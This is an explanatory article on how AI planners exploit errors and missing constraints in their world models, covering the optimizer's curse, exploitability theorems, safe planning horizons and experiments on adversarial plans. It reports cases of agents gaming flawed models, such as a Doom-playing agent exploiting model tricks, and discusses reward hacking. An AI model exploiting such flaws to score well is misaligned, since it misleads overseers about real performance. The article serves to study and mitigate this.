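# When AI planners exploit simplifications in their own world models

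## World models, planners and left-out constraints

A world model predicts what follows from an action. A planner is an algorithm, or a trained policy, that searches for the actions its world model predicts will do best. Together they let a machine test actions without taking them. A robot arm can compare thousands of ways of reaching for a cup before it moves, and a game program can try out sequences of moves before it plays one. But every model simplifies, and the planner ranks actions by how they score in the model, so the winning plan may score higher than it should because of something the model leaves out or gets wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

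Railways have a similar problem. Their planners draw up a timetable using a simplified model of the network, and trains then have to run to it even when doors jam.

### Where world models come from

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. It also reports that researchers still disagree about what the term means. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts systems called world models into renderers, which produce images; simulators, which predict how a state changes; and planners, which choose actions. Planning requires a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The simulator can come from data, program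 code or a physics engine.

The robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from about 62 hours of video of a table-top arm, plus a record of the gripper's position in each frame. The training used no information about which task a clip showed or whether the attempt succeeded. An encoder turns each camera frame into a grid of numbers, and the model takes the current grid and a proposed movement and predicts the next grid rather than an image. Researchers call such an encoding "latent", hence the term "latent world model". The model contains no explicit rule that solid objects cannot pass through each other, so whatever it has learned of that rule came from the clips.

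When a world model is written as code, people can at least read its rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy (2025) had a language model translate a game's written rules and some sample play into a Python program, with functions that compute the next state, list the legal moves and check whether the game is over. A conventional tree search then plans with that program. Murphy notes that the search will avoid illegal moves as long as the program is correct. According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), developers usually accept such a program once it predicts moves accurately on a sample of play. A check that a model must pass before a planner may use it is called an acceptance test.

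Physics engines are the third source of world models. Roboticists often plan with MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control* (Liang and Rakita, 2025) describes how the controller runs the simulator repeatedly to work out what the robot should do next. Because engineers wrote the physics, these models are the most explicit kind. They are also the most laborious to build, because a person has to model each new environment, as Xiong (2026) points out in *VisualPatchWorld*.

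A constraint can be missing from a world model because the training clips never showed it, because the written rules omitted it, or because an engineer left it out to simplify the model. The cause makes no difference to the planner, which only submits actions and receives a score.

### How a planner searches

The basic loop is to propose action sequences, predict their outcomes, keep the best and repeat. A common version is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, and the model predicts where each one leads. CEM keeps the few whose predicted outcomes score best, refits the distribution to them, and draws the next batch from it. After a set number of rounds, it returns the distribution's mean as the plan.

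The cost is usually a distance to the goal. In the pseudocode of *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), for example, it is the squared distance between the final state the model predicts and the encoding of a goal image. This is the predicted cost, while the true cost is the one that results when the plan is carried out. The released planner that Tian, Wen and Li (2026) study in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* draws 300 sequences a round, keeps 30 and runs for 30 rounds, so the model scores 9,000 candidates to produce one plan of 25 actions.

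The cross-entropy method (CEM) grew out of a 1997 algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives a toy example in which CEM must recover a hidden string of ten binary digits, and the only feedback is how many positions each guess gets right. With 50 guesses a round, it settled on the correct string, out of 1,024 possibilities, after three rounds. CEM is attractive because it can find rare solutions this quickly, but it homes in on whatever the scoring function rewards. In planning, the scoring function is the world model, so CEM also homes in on plans that score well only because of the model's errors.

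Other planners handle the scores differently. *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026), a robotics paper, compares several. Predictive sampling keeps only the best candidate, while model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all of them, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. With either method, the planner's only information about the world is still the predicted cost.

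Most robot systems use new observations as they carry out a plan. The arm in *V-JEPA 2* plans a sequence of movements, makes only the first, looks through its camera and plans again from its current position. This is called replanning, or model predictive control. It stops small prediction errors from piling up because each new plan starts from an observed state rather than a predicted one, but it does not by itself correct the model.

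### What happens when a limit is missing

A relaxed constraint is a limit that holds in reality but is missing from the model, or weaker there. Let F be the set of plans that reality allows and F′ the set that the model allows. If the model drops a limit and is otherwise right, F lies inside F′. Write c(x) for the cost of plan x. Then

min { c(x) : x in F′ } ≤ min { c(x) : x in F }.

A search over F′ includes every option in F and some extra ones, and extra options cannot make the best one worse. When a model leaves out a limit, its best predicted result is therefore always at least as good as the best result achievable in reality. If the plan with the best predicted result lies outside F, nobody can carry it out.

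Suppose a map shows a driver three routes across town: the ring road, which takes 30 minutes, the high street, which takes 26, and the old bridge, which takes 18. The bridge is closed, but the map doesn't show the closure. F therefore contains the ring road and the high street, while F′ contains all three routes. The planner chooses the bridge and predicts an 18-minute trip, although the fastest possible trip takes 26 minutes. This happens even if every travel time on the map is accurate and the missing closure is its only fault, because the closure affects the route that looks fastest.

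Suppose the bridge route took 28 minutes. The map would have the same fault, but the planner would pick the high street and the driver would never find out. An omission does harm only when it makes an impossible plan look better than every possible one. Two models with the same mistake can therefore perform differently, and the same model can work for one trip but fail on the next.

Replanning helps the driver, but only after a wasted trip to the bridge. If the bridge is 9 minutes away, the driver gets there, sees the barrier, turns round and takes the high street, for a total of 9 + 9 + 26 = 44 minutes, which is longer than any route on the map. This also assumes that somebody enters the closure on the map. If the planner updates only the car's position, the map still shows 9 minutes to go over the bridge and 35 by the high street, so the planner will recommend the bridge again.

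Learned models fit this picture only roughly. They can rule out plans that would work and misjudge costs in either direction, so F need not lie inside F′ and the inequality is no longer guaranteed. The bad case still looks much the same. In one navigation task that Tian and colleagues used, the planner's final plan reached the goal according to the model but ended on the wrong side of a wall in the simulator. Nobody had deleted the wall, but for that sequence of actions the model predicted the outcome as if the wall were not there.

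### Why people relax problems on purpose

Relaxation is still a standard tool in optimization, and the same inequality makes it useful. If the minimum objective value of the easier problem is 18, no solution to the hard problem can have a value below 18, and a solver can use that bound to assess its current solution.

Camponogara (2016), in *Integer Programming*, describes the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city in one round trip at the lowest total cost. The problem becomes easy to solve without the rule that the trip must be a single connected loop. The answer may then be several separate loops instead of a valid tour, but no valid tour can cost less. Camponogara also gives a small maximization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. One valid solution scores 7. Allowing fractions raises the best score to 59/7, about 8.4, so no whole-number solution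 can score more than 8, and the solution that scores 7 is at most 1 below the best possible.

Solving the relaxed problem sometimes settles the original too. Chiarandini's *Linear and Integer Programming* shows that if the relaxed optimum lies in F and has the same objective value in both problems, it is also optimal for the original, because no plan in F′, and therefore none in F, is better. The condition on objective value matters for world models, which can also be wrong about the value of a feasible plan. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original.

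AI planners have used relaxed models to guide their search for decades. In classical planning, an action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. Driving a truck from A to B makes "truck at B" true and "truck at A" false. The planners that Hoffmann (2011) describes in *The Metric-FF Planning System* ignore the second list, so in the relaxed task the truck is at both A and B and never has to drive back. Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is intractable, so Hoffmann's planner uses any relaxed plan and takes its length as a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. If no relaxed plan exists, the state is a dead end and the search can drop it.

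Hoffmann's planner uses a relaxed plan, in which a truck can be in two places at once, to decide where to search next. The search itself follows the exact rules, so the planner never executes the relaxed plan. Similarly, a travelling salesman solver that finds separate loops instead of a single tour uses their total length as a bound and keeps searching. By contrast, a robot that plans with a faulty world model executes the relaxed answer, as does a driver who follows an old map.

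### A timetable is a plan too

A train timetable fits the same description. In the basic model that Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues set out in *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*, the events are arrivals and departures, and a timetable gives each event a time. Activities link the events: a train runs to the next station, a train stands at a platform, passengers change trains. Each activity e, leading from event i to event j, has a minimum duration t(e). With π for the planned times, the timetable is feasible if

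π_j − π_i ≥ t(e) for every activity e.

The planner searches the feasible timetables for the one with the least total travel time, weighting each activity's duration by the number of passengers it carries. The result is the nominal plan, which is the best plan if every activity takes exactly as long as it does in the model.

Suppose a train leaves A at 8:00, takes 12 minutes to reach B, stops there for 2 minutes and takes 10 more to reach C. In the nominal plan, it is at B from 8:12 to 8:14 and arrives at C at 8:24. Passengers need 4 minutes to change trains at C, so a connecting train leaves at 8:28. One morning a door jams at B and the stop takes 5 minutes. The jammed door is a disturbance, an initial event that makes an activity take longer than planned. It causes delay, the difference between the planned and actual time of an event. The train leaves B and arrives at C 3 minutes late,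 and the connecting train also leaves 3 minutes late if it waits, even though it had no disturbance of its own.

The planner could have added a buffer, which is planned time beyond the technical minimum. With 2 spare minutes between B and C, the scheduled arrival is 8:26 and the connection is at 8:30. The train with the jammed door still reaches C at 8:27, but it and the connection are now only 1 minute late. The buffer adds 2 minutes of planned travel time on every ordinary day. The cost function treats those minutes as a penalty with no benefit, so on a simple line like this one the optimizer removes them all unless someone adds door delays to its model.

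The set argument also applies here. On a disturbed day, every activity takes at least t(e) and some take longer, so any timetable that trains could keep on such a day also satisfies the nominal constraints, but the reverse does not hold. The nominal model is therefore a relaxation of the model for any disturbed day, and its best plan tends to fall just outside the set of timetables that would work on such a day. Robust timetabling deals with how much protection to include and whether to count on repairs during the day. The basic model also covers only running, standing and changing trains. It has no rule that keeps two trains off the same piece of track, so a timetable can satisfy every inequality in the model and still be impossible on a day without disturbances.

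### Wrong dynamics, wrong goals and attackers

Model exploitation is related to a better-known problem, reward hacking, in which the system has a wrong or incomplete goal. Suppose the driver asks for the fastest route but forgets to mention a carsick child, and the planner, this time with a correct map, picks the high street and its forty speed bumps. The trip takes 26 minutes, as predicted, so the fault is in the request rather than the model. In the closed bridge example, the driver did want the fastest route, but the map was wrong about which routes exist.

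*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation and reward hacking in parallel. Exploitation occurs when some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under the world model and in reality, and reward hacking occurs when a pair does so under two reward functions, such as the stated one and the intended one. A system can have both faults, but the quickest way to tell them apart in practice is to compare the predicted outcome with the actual one. If they differ, the model needs work, and if they match but the owner is still unhappy, the goal does.

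Exploitation doesn't require an attacker, although someone could attack the planner by deleting the closure from the map to send traffic past a shop. Tian and colleagues compare planning to a familiar attack on image classifiers, in which a search adjusts an image until the classifier is confident that it shows a cat, though the image may look nothing like one. The ordinary search for a good plan can exploit errors in the world model in the same way. This isn't cheating, because the planner has no record of the closure to disregard and simply chooses the route with the smallest of three numbers, 18.

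## Why optimization seeks out a model's errors

The one fault in the driver's map was on the route that looked fastest. With three routes, that could be bad luck. When a planner compares thousands of plans, a similar result is likely, because the plan with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high. This happens even if the model is right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions, the highest estimate will be too high on average. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, it is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten options by 1.54.

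*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a formula that extends this to any number of options. If each estimate has probability F(v) of falling below v, all n fall below it with probability F(v)ⁿ, which determines the average of the highest estimate. For 100 plans, that average is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So if 100 routes all take 30 minutes and the map's times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the map will show about 25 minutes for the fastest-looking route.

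The planner in Tian and colleagues' study scores 9,000 plans for each one it produces, and for 9,000 plans the formula gives about 3.8. This overstates the effect in a real search because CEM's candidates resemble each other and some really are better than others.

For the proof, let W be the plan with the highest estimated value and B the plan with the highest true value. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher, so W's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as great as B's. Which plan is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's error averages zero, and W's must average zero or more.

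When plans are equally good, the curse only makes the driver's predicted arrival time wrong. When they differ, the planner may also choose a worse plan, although large differences make both problems smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing was one standard deviation of the error, the average disappointment was 0.54 and the planner found the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures were 0.07 and 98%. These figures come from their 2007 correction, which fixed a mistake in the original simulation. The mistake had made the curse seem to fade much faster as the spacing grew, with an average disappointment of only 0.22 at one standard deviation.

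Correlation between errors usually reduces the overestimate also. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company comparing ways to develop a field, where every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is there. A wrong guess moves all the estimates together, so it has less effect on which plan looks best. If the errors of 100 equally good plans have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the average overestimate halves, from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.25. Negative correlation makes the curse worse.

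Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates sceptically. The analyst starts with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are, and pulls each estimate towards it, pulling harder on the noisier ones. If the prior and the error sizes are right, this removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those probabilities.

### Errors that don't average out

Unlike random errors, which favour a different plan each time, a missing constraint always favours the same forbidden plans. If the mapping company pools 100 times as much traffic data, all from before the bridge closed, the random errors in its travel times shrink to a tenth of their former size. But the bridge still shows 18 minutes, and the planner still picks it. If a thousand routes cross the bridge, they all share the error, so ruling out one just makes the planner pick the next.

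*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example without noise. Someone must choose a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to its maximum at 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data on doses spread evenly over the range fits a straight line through the origin. The typical error is only about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising after 0.99, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and the true benefit is zero.

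A common safeguard is to choose a plan with a model fitted to one half of the data and score it with a model fitted to the other half. This works against random errors because they differ between the two models. Here both halves produce the same line, so both models make the same mistake.

The same study simulated a realistic case, the placement of refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. Bastani and colleagues built the simulation so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. The standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in studies of real placements. The gains in those studies may well be real, and one of the research teams has since established gains by a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions. But nobody could have distinguished real gains from the simulation's false ones using a model-based score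 alone. Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from optimized decisions. All but two relied on model-based scores, and 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to score it.

Learned world models make structural mistakes of this kind. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot's world model that predicts a cube will attach to the arm even when the gripper misses it. A better search can't fix this error, because the missed grasp is a good plan within the model. The researchers instead retrained the model on the robot's failures.

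### When the model and reality disagree about which plan is better

So far, error has meant how far off a plan's score is, but when choosing between plans, it matters more whether the scores rank them correctly. If a map underestimates every trip by 5 minutes, the fastest route still comes out first, but an error of one minute on a single road can put a slower route ahead of it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its theory on order alone. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The value of a policy, J, is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less, so higher is now better. A world model T′ and the true dynamics T are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

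J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The paper calls such a reversal a value inversion. The driver's map contains one, because the bridge looks like a better route than the high street on the map but is actually worse.

The theorem states that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

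The proof is easiest to picture as two landscapes over the same ground. Each point on the ground is a policy. Its height in one landscape is the policy's value in the model, and its height in the other is the policy's value in reality. At any point, each landscape has a gradient, the direction of steepest climb. If the two gradients point in different directions, some short step from that point goes uphill in the model and downhill in reality. A short step the opposite way from the same point goes downhill in the model and uphill in reality. The policies at the ends of these two steps form a value inversion, because the first has the higher value in the model and the second has the higher value in reality.

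The only way to avoid this is for the gradients to point in the same direction everywhere, in which case the two landscapes must rank every pair of policies identically. The argument uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to the whole space. But identical rankings would make the models equivalent, and the theorem assumes that they aren't.

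The inversions also involve policies that someone might use. The paper shows that the result holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for the set of almost deterministic policies.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than its theorem, since an imperfect model can be equivalent to reality. In one of the paper's examples, two models differ on up to 14% of the probability for the next state but rank the policies in the one-parameter family under study the same way.

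### Finite lists of plans

Real planners often choose from a finite list. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because a finite list contains no open subset, but this doesn't guarantee safety. For example, the driver chose from a list of three and still got an inversion.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recounts a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues about reward functions. For any finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, and any reward function, there is a non-trivial stand-in whose ranking of the policies differs only harmlessly. One ranking has a tie where the other has a preference, but no pair is reversed. The corresponding claim about transition models is false.

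The counterexample amounts to a game with two rooms and two buttons in each. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first room, the right button gives a reward of 1 in the second, and the player is equally likely to start in either. The transition model determines which room comes after each press. One policy always presses the rewarded button, a second always presses the other one, and a third always presses left. The first collects every reward, the second collects none, and the third falls strictly in between because it has an even chance of starting in the room where left is rewarded. This order holds wherever the buttons lead, so all transition models are equivalent, and none can be a harmless but non-equivalent stand-in for another.

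Nothing can go wrong in this game, but it shows that finiteness alone isn't enough for a guarantee like the one for rewards. It is an open question whether some extra condition on the task would be enough, and the paper says a neat answer is unlikely to exist.

The same comparison shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Exploitation involves two policies, one that is better in reality and one that is better only in the model. If both run in the real world, we can define a new reward for each state and action, proportional to how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better one does. The new reward ranks the worse policy higher and the true reward ranks it lower, though both rankings use the real dynamics.

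The reverse doesn't always work, because a faulty transition model can't reproduce every change in the reward function. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing left in any room and another rewards pressing right. They rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. An error about where the buttons lead can't reproduce this reversal, because it doesn't change the reward either policy receives.

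### The safe horizon

Some inversions are too small to matter, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy beats another by more than ε in the model and loses to it by more than ε in reality. This looser standard makes a guarantee possible for planners that don't look too far ahead.

The guarantee needs two more quantities. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times its face value, and the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). That gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It isn't a cut-off, since later rewards still count a little. The other quantity, δ, measures the model's error. For each state and action, compare the model's probabilities for the next state with the real ones and find the share that the model puts in the wrong place. δ is the largest such share anywhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the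 model is not ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

When ε = 1, the most a single step can earn, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, δ = 0.01 and H = 11 steps. If it misplaces at most 0.01%, δ = 0.0001 and H = 101 steps. A model with a hundredth of the error allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

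The formula rests on a bound from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). When the same policy runs in the model and in reality, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap between the two probability distributions over states, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. Earlier proofs instead added δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, their bound on the misplaced probability reaches 200% after 200 steps, even though no more than 100% can be misplaced. Lobel and Parr's bound is 87%.

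Adding up the rewards over all steps, they found that with effective horizon h the model can misjudge any policy's value by at most

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. The model therefore can't score one policy more than 1 above another that is actually better by more than 1, because its errors on the two would have to add up to more than 2, and each is at most 1.

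This bound cannot be tightened using ε and δ alone, because some pair of models reaches it. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks permanently. One button is safe, and the other breaks the machine with probability δ, but the model swaps the two. The model then underestimates the value of always pressing the truly safe button by exactly the bound, and overestimates the value of always pressing the other button by the same amount.

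### Compounding errors

The shrinking overlap is one form of a more general problem called compounding error. A world model that predicts many steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, it can be accurate over one step and still fail over many. Compounding error affects randomly chosen plans as well as optimized ones, but it gives the planner larger errors to select from.

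For continuous quantities such as position, the growth depends on whether the dynamics stretch errors or shrink them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that grows roughly as Lᴴ/(L − 1) times the one-step error, where H is now the number of predicted steps and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. Suppose the model adds up to 1 millimetre of error at each step. The total can reach about 19 centimetres after 20 steps if L is 1.2, but can never exceed 1 centimetre if L is 0.9. Other assumptions give other rates. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a bound on the error in predicted return that grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

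Measured error growth also varies. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a world model called MoSim had relatively low error over short predictions, but its error grew exponentially as the predictions got longer. A one-step accuracy test would have given little warning of this growth. The errors of three other models grew much more slowly. On a task with a spinning object, error even fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

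### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that short planning horizons can improve plans when the model comes from limited data. People already used short horizons to save computing time, but they assumed that this made the plans worse.

They generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour. They then planned in the estimated model with various discount factors and scored the resulting policies in the true world with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The loss was U-shaped in the planning horizon, because planning with a very short horizon missed later rewards and planning with a very long one relied too much on a poor model. The best discount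 factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than 3 steps.

Their explanation is related to the optimizer's curse. For fixed rewards, if only the immediate reward counts, the same policy is optimal under every transition model, barring ties. As the horizon lengthens, the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition model never shrinks, and for a world of this size it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. With a longer horizon, random model errors can therefore lead the planner to choose from a larger set of policies. Jiang and colleagues' bound on the loss has one term for short-sightedness, which falls as the horizon grows, and one for model error, which rises with the horizon and shrinks as data accumulate.

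The pattern also appeared when the rules were exact but the planner could only sample them. In the RockSample benchmark, a tree search did best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as the number of sampled runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the main result in random worlds. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found support for short horizons especially where the planner can't see the full state.

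Like the safe horizon, the horizon that Jiang and colleagues looked for is shorter when the model is worse. Theirs is the horizon that performs best on average when the errors come from small samples. The safe horizon rules out large inversions in the worst case, whatever caused the errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting plan is any good. A planner that looks only one step ahead may be safe by this standard and still drive into a dead end.

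### From an inversion to a bad plan

The exploitability theorem shows that an inversion exists somewhere among the policies, but the inversion may be small. Two routes whose travel times differ by one second can form one. In the paper's two exploitable examples, where the highest possible value is 10, the largest tolerance at which the models were still exploitable was 0.66 in one and 4.35 in the other. The safe-horizon theorem guaranteed only that these figures were no higher than 8.79 and 8.52.

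The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will find the inversion. A hill-climbing planner follows the gradient of the modeled value, while the proof uses a direction in which the modeled value rises and the true value falls. As long as the gradients of the two values are less than 90 degrees apart, a small enough step along the model's gradient also improves the true value. A planner could therefore improve the true value a lot before the errors in an exploitable model began to matter.

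Some inversions cause no disappointment. Suppose the map wrongly shows a 15-minute tunnel as closed. The driver takes the high street, arrives after 26 minutes as predicted, and never learns that the tunnel was open. The map ranks the two routes in the wrong order because it undervalues the better one. This fits the theorem's definition of exploitation, although no plan looked better than it was.

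The damage varies between systems, so it has to be measured. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-jointed arm swings itself upright, and found only small differences over 30 test episodes. It suggests two likely reasons, a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Tian and colleagues, however, found that predicted costs kept falling during a search while the true cost levelled off or rose. The damage also depends on the planner's design. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) calls the exploitation it measured "planner-mediated" because, in its simplest test worlds, changing the planner nearly eliminated the exploitation even though the model was still wrong.

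Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also worked on the theorem, write in *RENEW* (2026) that exploitation is "essentially unavoidable" for imperfect models but in practice is concentrated where the model is uncertain. This helps with learned models that can estimate their own uncertainty, since safeguards such as pessimism and ensembles rely on those estimates. It helps less when someone forgot to write a rule into a program, because the program gives no indication of uncertainty.

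The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robot models in their current form. The measure δ suits these models especially poorly. If a model predicts a single exact position for a cup and is wrong by a millimetre, it assigns zero probability to the true position, so δ is 1, the same as if it had predicted a position in another room.

Missing constraints raise a different problem, because δ depends on the single worst prediction. On the driver's map, crossing the bridge always leads to the far bank, but in reality it never does. That one error makes δ equal to 1 even if the map is right about every other road. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε, which is 2 steps for ε = 1. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead sets the planning horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around it. Such a planner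 could look far ahead on familiar roads and only a short way near the bridge, provided its data included an attempt to cross.

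## Longer search in learned world models can produce worse plans

Researchers saw planners exploit learned models well before anyone measured how often it happens. In their 2018 paper *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same name), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player for a version of the video game Doom in which it has to dodge fireballs. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a model to predict the next frame and whether the player dies, and then trained the player entirely inside that model. In some early runs, the player found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it started to form, though neither trick works in the real game.

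The model had a temperature setting, which controls how random its predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired. A player trained there scored 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game, slightly less than the 210 that random play earns. A player trained at 1.15 scored only 918 in the model but 1,092 in the real game. The lowest temperature in effect relaxes a constraint, because without fireballs the player can survive with almost any movement and has no reason to learn to dodge.

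Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, tracked predicted and true reward during a single search. Their model of "half-cheetah", a simulated two-legged runner with six controls, kept predicting a high reward while the true reward fell. The gap was larger when the search followed the model's gradient than when it used the cross-entropy method (CEM). No gap appeared on a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the model was accurate after a few episodes.

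They also trained a model on about half a million steps of data from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, then searched for a plan to raise the reactor's output quickly. After 10,000 rounds of gradient search, the plan moved the valves abruptly, and running it on the simulated reactor pushed the pressure over its limit. So a planner can exploit its model even when the system is simple and the dataset isn't small.

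### Executing the plan after every round

These were single cases. Tian and colleagues measured how often a search ends in a bad plan, using world models that other teams had released. In their main tests, they ran DINO-WM on 148 problems from Wall, where an agent has to go through a door into another room. They ran LeWM on 200 problems from Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and 200 from TwoRoom, another task with a door.

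The planner was CEM, again with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. It normally returns only its last plan. Tian and colleagues took the plan after every round, ran it from the start in the simulator without replanning, and recorded whether it reached the goal. They also compared each plan's predicted cost with its true cost, which they computed from the frame the simulator actually reached.

On the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling during this decline, so the plans would have seemed to be improving to anyone who tracked only that number. The success rate fell much less on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

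Some candidates score well because they are good, and others because the model underestimates their cost (the optimizer's curse). The balance between the two changes during the search. Tian and colleagues executed 50 Wall candidates from a round and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. The average was 85% in round 10 but 44% in round 20, so by then most of the difference that CEM was selecting on was model error.

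### Bad plans are hard to spot in advance

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. Some adversarial plans on Wall used larger actions than any in the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the usual planning cost doesn't discourage such actions, because it depends only on where the model predicts that the plan will end.

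Limiting every action to the range in the training data did not reliably fix the problem. It raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61 and on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, and limits on single actions cannot rule out such sequences.

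Tian and colleagues also tried to flag adversarial plans before running them. They took problems that CEM had solved in some round and tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

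The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The search selected these plans because their predicted endings look like the goal, which is an ordinary image. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real frame is. Scores based on the size of the planned actions reached up to 0.63 on Wall but at most 0.56 on Cube.

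### Counting the solutions a planner loses

Tian and colleagues couldn't reliably flag individual bad plans, but they could measure how often a planner ends up with one. They ran the planner once on each problem and executed its plan after every round. They then took the problems solved in at least one round and calculated the adversarial rate, which is the share of them that the final plan failed. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, and its final plan failed 64 of those, a rate of 52%. In all 61 cases on Wall and 21 on Cube where they could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced.

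The test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier in the search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The seven with higher failure rates include three world models and two planners, CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), so the problem isn't limited to one world model or planner.

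The adversarial rate overstates the harm of a long search because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 30 plans works. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems, but its best single round solved only about 83, so stopping there would still have missed about 39. Between that round and the last, the net loss was about 25 problems, rather than the 64 counted by the rate. On Cube, it was about 9 rather than 25. The rate still helps identify which planners need repair, and about 50 problems are enough for a first estimate. But the test has to run many plans from the same starting point, which is easy in a simulator and slow on a real robot.

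### The round-trip check

Unlike an image that fools a classifier, a plan can be checked against its own actions, which should match the changes that the model predicts. Tian and colleagues based their repair on this comparison, which they call the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

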